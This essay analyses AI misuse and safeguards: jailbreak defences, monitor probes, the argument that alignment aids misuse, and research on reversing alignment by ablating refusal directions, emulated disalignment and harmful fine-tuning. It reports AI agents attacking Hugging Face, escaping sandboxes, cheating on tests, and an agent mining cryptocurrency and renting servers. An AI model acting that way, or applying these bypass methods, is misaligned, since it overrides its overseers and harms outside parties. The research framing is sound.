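The US government briefly seemed to demand perfection. The National Security Agency had concluded that users could get around Fable 5's guardrails, and officials said in mid-June that Anthropic had to fix this before it could release Fable 5 again, according to *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese news report by 张. Independent experts warned that this might be impossible. Officials also said that their agencies lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak, so Anthropic should look for them itself and report its findings. In the end the government settled for a fix to one jailbreak technique.

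There is good evidence that strong prevention burdens both developers and users. FAR.AI says that the best safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which it says has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers. Users also have requests blocked. These burdens are large, but at least two companies have managed them while selling popular products. Gleave called the remaining work an engineering and business problem that does not need a research breakthrough.

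The evidence also suggests that today's safety training is not enough on its own. Open-weight models, which have little else to protect them, are the easiest to break, and the most robust commercial products all have further layers of protection. Fredrikson also noted that some models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when they have tools. None of this rules out a much better form of training. Gleave, for example, is optimistic about removing dangerous material from the data before a model's first stage of training. Most developers avoid this because that stage is so expensive.

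The claim that layered safeguards cannot deter most attackers has the weakest support, since nobody knows how many would-be attackers give up. Gleave worked on related problems for a decade and long believed that attackers would always win. He now thinks that, with the right technology, defenders have the advantage when the harm requires long and detailed help from a language model. An attacker can fool an image classifier by adding noise too faint to see, but a jailbroken language model has to understand a harmful request and keep helping for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Gleave also finds that, even after a successful jailbreak, it is very hard to stop a model from mentioning the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

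Layered defenses work well only if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguise works against every layer, one in ten does. Gleave worries about this kind of shared failure with probes, which are monitors that use little compute to examine activity inside the network. Probes depend on the same internal activity as the model's own refusals, so an attack that gets past the refusals may also get past the probe.

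Account bans are another weak layer of defense. Anthropic blocks users in China, yet Gleave said everyone he knew there had an account, because resellers make bans easy to evade. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without forcing users to identify themselves.

The record is consistent with good safeguards stopping casual attackers and slowing down experts. Even that protection may last only until an expert shares a working jailbreak.

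### The comparison with computer security

Many specialists don't find this surprising, because ordinary software has the same problem. No browser or operating system is free of security flaws, yet few people conclude that computer security is hopeless. Companies try to make flaws rare and hard to find, pay outsiders to report them, and repair them quickly. Anthropic has copied much of this. When Fable 5 returned, the company started a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and announced a team to watch for reports around the clock. Gleave and co-authors want all developers to have effective reporting channels.

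Prices for jailbreaks have also begun to look like prices for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals and governments pay large sums for zero-days. Gleave expects jailbreaks of the best-protected models to become similar assets, hard to find and kept secret.

The comparison is less reassuring about repairs. Anthropic itself notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code, and once engineers have corrected it they can check that the old attack no longer works. Because a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct, the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's bypass may not stop variations on the technique.

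Developers of hosted models can deploy a fix to every customer at once, which most software makers and developers of open-weight models cannot do. Some hospitals take more than a year to install a security update, and in that time attackers can exploit a flaw that the software maker has already fixed. Anthropic runs Fable on servers it controls, so a new classifier protects all its customers as soon as it is deployed.

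A common saying in computer security is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to block them all. jeybird248 applies this to language models in *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* and blames research incentives for part of the problem, since a paper that breaks something is easier to write than one that protects it. If that is true, published work makes defence look more hopeless than it is. The saying is also only partly true for a product with monitoring, because the defender has to notice an attacker only once, while an attacker who wants help over many days has to avoid every monitor every time.

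When a company is hacked through a flaw that had a known repair, people blame the company for not applying it. If FAR.AI is right that defences existed for every weakness it found, then most of the failures on its leaderboard similarly happened because developers did not use defences that research had already produced. Critics have a stronger case against AI safety research itself when experts attack the strongest products or when models are open-weight, because nobody has a dependable defence for those cases.

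### Whether the failures also predict misalignment

Failure to prevent misuse does not obviously predict failure to prevent misalignment, though some critics see broken safeguards and uncontrolled AI agents as parts of one problem. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), for example, lists Anthropic's September report on misuse alongside the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Google.

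The best reason to expect a connection is that developers use the same training methods to teach a model to refuse criminals and to teach it to avoid harmful actions when it works alone. In both cases, they reward good behaviour in a limited set of situations. If refusals fail in unfamiliar situations, other good behaviour may fail there too, and a model working alone will meet such situations all the time. In Fredrikson's example, models that refuse in conversation comply once they have tools, which shows that a change of setting is enough to weaken the refusal.

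The connection is weaker in other respects. Jailbreakers search for the rare prompt that makes a model misbehave, and most users do not, so a model could be easy to jailbreak and still behave well in nearly all its ordinary work. A jailbroken model is also usually doing what its user wants, so its behavior reveals little about whether it would pursue aims of its own.

The incidents are poor evidence that safeguards failed. Fredrikson pointed out that the recent escapes from sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which companies test models, happened during tests of hacking ability with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI had removed the cyber safeguards from the model that attacked Hugging Face, and Gleave thought its training might well have encouraged the behaviour. In his view, models have been cheating on tests for years but have become more capable. They once edited the test questions,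 and can now find an unknown flaw in widely used software and break into another company.

Gleave was more disturbed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which he described as a failure of monitoring and control. That failure makes the record on misuse more relevant, because monitoring is supposed to catch criminals as well as runaway agents. He found it arguably scarier that ROME, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere. This looks less like cheating on a test and more like gathering resources for itself.

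A capable misaligned model could also be harder to stop than any jailbreaker. It might know how its monitors work and could look for weaknesses during every task it performs. But the developer has far more control over its own model than over an anonymous customer, since it can retrain the model, inspect its internal activity and run the same test many times. Failures to stop human attackers are a reason to doubt that current monitoring would contain such a model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether training will produce one.

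## The argument that alignment makes misuse easier

Alignment could make misuse easier because training an AI system to do what people want makes it more useful to everyone, including people who want something terrible. A system that ignores instructions is of little use to a criminal. Alignment could have this effect even if every safeguard held, because safeguards mostly restrain customers, and the person with bad intentions may own the system.

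Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out this argument in a 2025 paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that pursues goals and is much better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try to, because power and resources help with almost any goal.
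3. An aligned AGI would do what the people controlling it want, so its power would become theirs.
4. Some of those people would use it to dominate or harm everyone else.
5. Better alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely.

The second premise is widely disputed. An AGI might have more to lose than to gain from seizing power, or it might act on a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal relentlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system would have little to lose by seizing power, and that training favours useful habits, which could include gathering power. They claim only that the premise is credible. Rejecting it would not answer the objection to alignment, though, because if misaligned AGI were fairly harmless, alignment would remove less danger and still give great power to whoever controlled the system.

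### Whose wishes the system follows

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it is too quick to conclude from the definition of alignment alone that alignment makes misuse easier, because the result depends on which people the system serves. They call those people the alignment target.

Suppose an AGI serves only the interests of a company's 20 directors. They could have it ruin a competitor or overthrow a government. If the AGI instead serves everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody whose interests it would ignore. So alignment does not increase misuse by definition. But aligning an AGI this broadly may not be possible. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, thought a system could not be aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

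There are other ways to avoid the tradeoff in principle. A system could share its controllers' present goals without adopting their later ones, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment. A statically aligned AGI built to cure diseases would keep working on cures after its owner had turned to conquest, while a dynamically aligned one would adopt the new goal, which makes long and complicated misuse possible. Static alignment is also risky, because the owner may change goals for good reasons and the system won't follow. Developers could also give a system goals with a natural end point, or build one that relies on simple rules of thumb instead of planning. Either might make the system less inclined to seek power without making it more useful to a tyrant.

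It is therefore possible in principle to align a system without increasing misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less hopeful about doing so in practice, because the methods that align a system with one group can usually realign it with another.

### What particular techniques do

They support this by going through techniques that researchers already use or study.

| Technique | Purpose | Effect on misuse, in their assessment |
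|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes activity inside the network to make a model more honest, for example, or less inclined to seek power | Raises the risk, because the same method can push the other way |
| Learning from feedback, including reinforcement learning from human feedback | Makes a model helpful, honest and harmless | Helpfulness and honesty raise the risk, while harmlessness lowers it |
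| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from people | Raises the risk, because a new controller can redirect the system |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when the input is strange or hostile | May lower the risk, with no direct way of raising it |

How much a technique helps an abuser depends on their access to the model. Changing a network's internal activity requires developer-level access or a copy of the weights. Retraining requires at least access to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Anyone can do both with an open-weight model, and so can someone who steals the weights of a closed one.

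A model's honesty can make misuse easier because criminals need true answers. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude, for example, would have saved time if Claude had never invented passwords.

Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on written principles. The paper that introduced the method had already admitted that it could be misused. In a passage that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, the paper says the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

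Harmlessness training complicates the verdict on learning from feedback. Commercial models are trained to be both helpful and harmless, so the effect on their customers depends on how well the refusals hold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous even without refusals. This is true of base models, at least when unskilled people use them.

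The researchers who argue that alignment makes misuse easier call their conclusion plausible but speculative. They covered only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly and did not measure how much any technique adds to misuse.

### What InstructGPT showed in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues had measured something close to this three years earlier. They prompted GPT-3 and an InstructGPT model of the same size with the openings of texts that tend to draw out toxic language, such as insults and threats. They then used software to score how toxic each continuation was.

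| What the researchers told the models | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| To be safe and respectful | Less toxic |
| Nothing | About equally toxic |
| To be toxic | Much more toxic |

Human raters confirmed the first two results on 1,729 of the openings. The training had made the model more responsive to users' preferences, so a polite user got politer text and a malicious user got nastier text. When nobody expressed a preference, the model was no nastier or kinder than before. Because the two models were the same size, scale can't explain the difference.

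InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions unlike most of its training examples. It could write a story in French and answer questions about computer code, although French and code made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. A model can therefore start following harmful requests without being trained on them.

A skilled user could make up some of the difference. On ordinary requests, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. Adding a few worked examples to each of GPT-3's prompts lowered that to 71 percent, where 50 percent would have been a tie. Training a model to follow instructions probably gives the most help to people who don't know how to prompt a base model well.

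This experiment is now mostly of historical interest because most current commercial models, unlike InstructGPT, have been trained to refuse a plain request for hateful text. The result still applies to helpful-only models and to open-weight models that someone has retrained not to refuse. Writing insults also requires no expertise, so the test measured how willing the model was to do harm but revealed little about how much harm it could do.

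### Whether the world would be safer without alignment

Even if alignment helps some criminals, the world might be more dangerous without it. The usual argument for alignment research is based only on the danger of AI escaping its designers' control. If bad people can use controllable AI, then alignment does some harm as well as good, but this does not show which is greater.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argued that the harms of one approach to alignment probably outweigh its benefits. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed building agents around a language model and storing the agents' goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. People could then state a goal without turning it into a formula, and could read the agent's plans. Yum accepted that this would make alignment easier, but pointed out that a harmful goal would be just as easy to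 write down.

Yum gave three reasons to expect more harm than good. Some harms, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, could be irreversible, while no benefit would guarantee humanity's survival. Criminals don't have to wait for tests and approval as legitimate projects do. Destroying something is also generally easier than keeping it working.

Being able to read an AI agent's plans could even encourage criminals to use it. Yum suggests that an organisation that wanted AI to help it build a biological weapon might hold back for fear of an error, but go ahead once it could check the agent's reasoning. Simply believing that the system was under control might be enough to persuade the organisation to proceed.

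In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agreed that there may be a difficult tradeoff but rejected Yum's pessimistic conclusion. Yum had listed good and bad uses of aligned AI and argued that the bad outweighed the good. Many of these uses, such as surveillance and cancer detection, depend on advances in computer vision and language models that would happen anyway, so Kirk-Giannini argued that the right comparison is between the future with an alignment method and the future without it. Yum had also left out the largest potential benefit, a lower chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

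A small calculation shows how alignment can make misuse likelier and still make the world safer. Let a be the chance that a powerful system does what its controllers want. Let m be the chance of catastrophe if it does, and t the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The total risk is:

a × m + (1 − a) × t

Suppose m is 10 percent and t is 30 percent. Raising a from 50 to 90 percent increases the risk from misuse from 5 to 9 percent, but cuts the risk from misalignment from 15 to 3 percent. The total falls from 20 to 12 percent. If the values of m and t were swapped, the same improvement in alignment would raise the total from 20 to 28 percent.

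Much of the disagreement is therefore about t. Yum argued that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, and gave examples such as a program that was meant to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini replied that people who fear misalignment worry about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended. Events since then favour Kirk-Giannini, as OpenAI's agents competently broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

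Yum's argument is stronger over longer periods, because developers might solve misalignment permanently, but the risk of a bad controller returns whenever control changes hands or a controller's intentions change. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 percent a year, it would reach about 40 percent over 50 years. An estimate of m that covers only the first few years will be far too low.

The calculation also assumes that people would build the same systems at the same time whether or not they could align them. Charlie Steiner gives a reason to doubt this in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, describing alignment as "a type of capability" because a brilliant AI that doesn't do what anyone wants is useless. Researchers pursued reinforcement learning from human feedback for the sake of alignment, but it turned out to be commercially valuable and may have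 hastened the arrival of more powerful AI. Steiner is concerned about AI with bad motives, whoever owns it, but if powerful AI arrives sooner, society also has less time to prepare for people who would misuse it.

Steiner thinks alignment researchers' contribution to these methods is too large to dismiss on the grounds that companies would soon have developed them anyway. Only about 50 papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness in deep learning, and few of those concerned the kind that matters for very advanced AI. The field is much larger now, so one researcher's work probably makes less difference.

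### When the owner is the one misusing the system

Refusal training enforces the wrong rules when the company has bad aims or a government imposes its own. The misuse then needs no jailbreak.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They accept that people disagree about the limits of free speech. They count a use of alignment as misuse at least when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The second test is loose enough to cover many ordinary commercial biases, but most of their examples don't depend on it.

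Their examples match the stages of safety work closely:

| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship | Cost and durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training text | Removing unsafe or adult websites | Chinese companies filter out text that breaks political rules | Very expensive, but hard to undo |
| Training after the base stage | Teaching refusals of dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them political | Cheaper, but further training can undo it |
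| Controls on the finished product | System prompts and classifiers that block harmful answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal | Cheapest, and easy to change |

Private owners can do the same. According to Ball and Hackemann, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disliked, and the model's tone soon shifted. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from the system prompt, which an owner can rewrite in minutes. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler, which its owner presumably did not want. A model that followed its owner's intentions more closely would have pushed the same politics without embarrassing him, and users would have been less likely to notice.

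These cases are good evidence that owners use alignment methods for censorship and propaganda, but weaker evidence that alignment research has made censorship much more effective. Governments controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed, and keyword lists don't depend on alignment research. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can also ban a model. Some political bias arises without any decision by the model's owner. Western models tend to give more censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped much of the Chinese text they were trained on.

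Better classifiers probably help censors. A keyword filter that blocks every mention of a protest will also block harmless history homework, which annoys users and makes the product worse. A classifier that can tell the two apart lets a censor suppress discussion of the protest with much less of this disruption. AI companies want better classifiers for the same reason, to block harmful requests without blocking harmless ones.

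Robustness, the technique that looked safest in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's assessment, is more troubling when the threat comes from the model's owner. The training that stops a criminal from extracting malware could also stop someone in China from getting an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view on which jailbreaks are a "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. They don't adopt this view themselves, but it follows that making models impossible to jailbreak would make the world safer only if their owners had chosen reasonable rules.

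#### Concentrated power

Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and informers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. Besides helping a dictator control information, reliable and obedient AI could replace many of these people and remove a check on power that has existed throughout history. A dictator may therefore gain more from alignment than a terrorist does, because a dictator already has money, computers and territory and mainly lacks subordinates who never disobey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a government could force a developer's staff to realign a system that started out with decent goals.

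Leaving powerful AI unaligned would not be a useful protection against misuse. If a dictator could not control such a system, it would endanger everyone else as well as the dictator.

In a post called *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI X-risk concerns*, Simeon Campos argues that a company that mainly fears misuse and believes it is more ethical than its rivals has a reason to race to build AGI first, which leaves less time to prevent accidents. This tradeoff comes from the beliefs of the company's leaders, so it could arise even if alignment techniques didn't help criminals. Campos thinks most other measures, such as audits and licences, reduce the risks of both misuse and accidents.

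Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour measures that make both misuse and takeover less likely, including slower competition, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm. Other social measures involve a tradeoff. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely and helps independent safety researchers, but it also lets more people misuse the model.

Ball and Hackemann's remedies create a similar conflict. They want governments to preserve competition between many models, so that no single owner decides what people can read. They also want independent tests that measure which information each model suppresses, because a transparency law doesn't help when the government is the censor. The tests would do little for criminals, but competition might help them, because a criminal can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

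### Whether good values would solve the problem

An obvious response is to build AI that refuses terrible orders from anyone, including its owner. That would be value alignment, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is mostly about intent alignment. They accept that a highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, although it might still have particular weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

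It is hard to get anyone to build such a system and keep it that way. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and companies and governments want to put their own interests first. Whoever trains the system also chooses its values, so an owner with bad intentions could give it bad values at the start or, unless it resisted retraining, replace good ones later.

Corrigibility is supposed to prevent a system from resisting retraining. A system that won't let a dictator change its goals may also refuse to let a responsible developer correct a mistake in them. To refuse only the dictator, the system would have to judge who is responsible, and its developers would have to trust that judgement before they had any chance to correct it. Value alignment could greatly reduce misuse if developers got the values right the first time, but if they got them wrong, the system's resistance to retraining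 would make the misalignment harder to fix.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour. They call this programme worst-case AI safety. It would make systems somewhat less useful, so companies have little reason to fund it.

Another reply to the argument is that a system must be able to do harm as well as willing to. InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions in 2022 but was far too weak to run a cyberattack. Today's leading models refuse most such requests but would be much more dangerous to release without safeguards. So most of the increase since 2022 in what a criminal could gain has come from greater capability. Some dangerous systems hardly need to follow instructions at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention specialised AI that can predict new, highly toxic chemicals. A person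 can exploit such a system without conversing with it.

Capability and alignment are hard to separate in a general-purpose model. InstructGPT's success against a far larger GPT-3 suggests that teaching a model to follow instructions can matter more to its users than making it much larger. Criminals and honest customers both need a model that is capable and follows instructions, so developers will keep training models to follow instructions whatever safety researchers decide. Researchers have more choice about additional work, such as stronger refusals or tools for changing a model's internal activity, which differs in whom it helps.

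Yum, Ball and Hackemann, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung all stop short of calling for an end to alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the method. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal its weights, as well as by its users.

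## The claim that better-aligned models are easier to turn

In a March 2025 opinion column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, West and Aydin argue that the better developers align a model with one set of values, the easier it may be for someone else to make it serve the opposite set. They call this the AI alignment paradox, and they hedge the central claim with "may".

The argument starts from the observation that a model can't reliably avoid bad behaviour unless it can tell bad from good. Alignment training should therefore sharpen that distinction inside the network. Once the distinction is separate from everything else the model has learned, an adversary could reverse it without affecting the model's fluency or technical skill. In a model that distinguishes good from bad less clearly, the same change might fail or damage other abilities.

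The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment sharpens a model's internal distinction between good and bad behaviour.
2. A sharper distinction is easier to invert.
3. Adversaries have the access they need to invert it.
4. Better alignment therefore makes a model more vulnerable.

"Easier to turn" could mean that reversing a model takes less effort, or that the reversed model behaves worse than it otherwise would. West and Aydin mostly mean the first, but some of the most relevant experiments measure the second.

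### Changing the network, the prompt or the answer

West and Aydin describe three forms of the paradox. In the first, the adversary changes the model's internal state, the list of numbers that describes the network's activity as it processes a prompt. A contrast in behaviour often corresponds to roughly the same shift in those numbers across prompts. In their example, a model could answer a question in a pro-Putin, neutral or anti-Putin way, and the adversary can push the answer in either direction by adding or subtracting the shift. They expect this to work best on a well-aligned model, because its pro-Putin states should form a distinct cluster.

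In the second form, the adversary changes only the prompt, for instance by getting the model to play a character with bad values. West and Aydin cite Wolf and colleagues as theoretical and empirical evidence that such prompts work better on a model with a sharper sense of good and bad, although Wolf and colleagues left the effect of reinforcement learning as an open conjecture. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, instead attributes the success of these attacks to a model's ability to learn from instructions in the prompt, which is much of what makes it useful. On that account, a capable model with weak alignment would be just as easy to manipulate.

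In the third form, the model answers normally and a second model rewrites the answer to fit the adversary's values. An aligned model can help train the rewriter, because it is good at correcting slanted text, and its corrections show how slanted and neutral versions differ. West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that can't build its own chatbot, so it runs a website that forwards questions to a foreign chatbot and edits the replies.

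Alignment training can't prevent this, because the editing happens after the model has finished. But editing can only change the slant of an answer and can't add technical steps that the model refused to give, so it is more useful to propagandists than to weapon makers.

### Where the distinction comes from

Some direct evidence indicates that alignment changes how a model represents harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of parameters that models depend on to produce harmful answers. Removing them greatly reduced harmful answers, including types of harm the researchers had not used to find those parameters, and did only limited damage to other abilities. This separation between producing harmful answers and other abilities appeared mainly in aligned models, which supports the first premise. In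 this experiment, though, the separation helped the defender, who could remove the parameters behind the harmful answers.

A sharp distinction can also form before any alignment training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small base models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text gave the models a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. The researchers then nudged the models' internal activity away from toxic language:

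| Training text | Toxicity score before the nudge | After a weak nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 |
| Clean text plus 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 |

The model trained on more abusive text was more toxic at first but ended up much less toxic, with almost no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. When a model represents a concept cleanly, anyone who can access that representation can use it to control the model's behavior. Li and colleagues used this control to reduce toxicity, and an attacker could presumably use it to increase it.

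West and Aydin also treat knowing what is bad and declining to do it as nearly the same thing, but the two seem to be separate in models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one internal direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Such an attack disconnects the model's moral knowledge from its behaviour without inverting that knowledge. Training that sharpens the knowledge wouldn't necessarily weaken the connection.

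### Refusal as a single direction

The best-known evidence for the second premise is about refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they took the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The result was a single direction, which is one fixed pattern of change across the numbers that make up the model's internal state.

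Erasing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

The result fits West and Aydin's picture of a switch separate from a model's other abilities. However, the method removes the refusal direction rather than inverting it. This leaves roughly a helpful-only model, which will help a thief as willingly as a nurse. That is enough for most misuse, but it only returns the attacker to the position they had before safety training. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a technique's failure to prevent misuse does not mean it has made misuse easier.

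#### Whether it is really one direction

Later research found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions, in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these refusals differed substantially, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

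The extra complexity offers little protection. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of the directions, the models refused more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mostly affected how they refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for more detail. Erasing the safety direction left many other kinds of refusal in place, but it removed most safety refusals, which are the only ones an attacker who wants help with a crime needs to remove.

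#### A test of sharper refusals

This doesn't establish that a sharper refusal is easier to remove, because Arditi and colleagues didn't compare more and less aligned versions of a model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison by testing three versions of one Llama 2 chat model. One had only its original safety training. Another had extra training that disturbed the numbers representing the input text, and the third had extra training that disturbed activity deeper in the network. The researchers measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests lay in two dimensions, then erased each version's refusal direction.

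| Version | Share of the difference in two dimensions | Harmful requests still refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, deeper disturbance | 74% | 17% |
| Original safety training | 54% | 20% |
| Extra training, input disturbance | 49% | 38% |

The order fits the second premise, since the most concentrated refusals were the easiest to erase. But there are only three versions, and the gap between 17 and 20 percent could be chance. The last row also counts against the paradox as a whole. The type of training mattered more than the amount, since the version in that row had received more safety training than the original and was much harder to turn.

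### Emulated disalignment

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that a base model and its aligned version gave to each possible next word. Words that alignment had made less likely tended to lead to harmful answers. The difference between the two models therefore shows what the developer tried to suppress, and someone who has both models can use it to favour harmful answers without training anything.

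The researchers tested this on four families of open-weight models. As a baseline, they told the base model to be malicious. They also tried a version of the method without the aligned model, which contrasted the base model with itself under good and bad instructions. The table gives the average share of answers that automated detectors classified as harmful.

| Family | Base model told to be malicious | Contrast without the aligned model | Contrast with the aligned model |
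|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say their method doubles the base models' harmfulness, which is about right for Alpaca and somewhat too high for the rest. Alignment itself adds 6 to 10 percentage points, the difference between the third and fourth columns. This is a real drawback of releasing an aligned model alongside its base model, because the pair can produce worse text than the base model could alone.

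The detectors measured how nasty the text was, not whether it would help anyone commit a crime. They also counted harmful replies to innocent questions, though such replies are unpleasant but of little use to a criminal.

A second experiment came closer to testing the paradox. Zhou and colleagues trained seven aligned models from one base model, varying only how strongly the training pushed toward safety, over a 64-fold range. Through most of that range, the safer a model was, the more harmful its reversed version became. The pattern did not hold at the strongest setting, where the reversed models tended to give short answers with little harmful content. Training a model directly to be harmful worked better than reversal at that setting. The researchers suspect that their word-by-word shortcut for reversing a model is too crude when alignment has changed the model so much.

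### Emergent misalignment

A model's behaviour can also turn malicious when nobody is trying to change its values. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

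The researchers traced much of this to a pattern of internal activity that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. If West and Aydin are right, we would expect to find a single pattern like this that controls bad character broadly.

If alignment made models easier to turn, models without safety training should be harder to turn. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on such models, known as helpful-only models. When the models learned from written examples of bad advice, safety training made no meaningful difference. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. This is some of the best evidence against the claim, because the two kinds of model differed mainly in their safety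 training.

The cause of emergent misalignment is unsettled. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations that include bad personas and simple forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training. It also cites a finding that the effect seems to occur in base models. In the paper's experiments, even training on the top-rated answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers contain no bad values to copy, so forgetting probably explains part of the effect.

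The flip is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to restore good behaviour in a model trained on insecure code. That helps a developer who notices the problem, but it is no use against an attacker who has the weights and wants the model to stay malicious.

### Whether more alignment training makes reversal faster

Two groups varied the amount of safety training and then tried to undo it. The clearest support for the claim that better-aligned models are easier to turn comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

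Their theory suggests a less pessimistic reading. It compares each body of training text to a spring that is stiffer when there is more text. The effects of safety training are lost first because it uses far less text than the base stage. That would be a reason to do more safety training.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test and got a different result. Unsafe training quickly returned their models to where they had started, however long the safety training had lasted. The variety of the safety examples mattered more. Models trained on varied examples became safer and lost their safety more slowly than models trained on a fixed refusal template. Deliberately misaligned models were just as unstable, returning to normal after a few steps of harmless training.

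Their mathematics doesn't imply that reversal gets steadily easier as alignment improves. Let p be the chance that a model gives a safe answer. In the simplest case, where its safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, the model's built-in pull away from safety is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This effect is strongest when p is about 79 percent. At 99 percent it is a tenth as strong, because the model almost never produces the unsafe answers that further training would build on. A very safe model should therefore lose its safety slowly at first and then faster. The theory covers small amounts of one kind of training, and Huang and colleagues don't know whether it holds at industrial scale.

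### What outer layers hide

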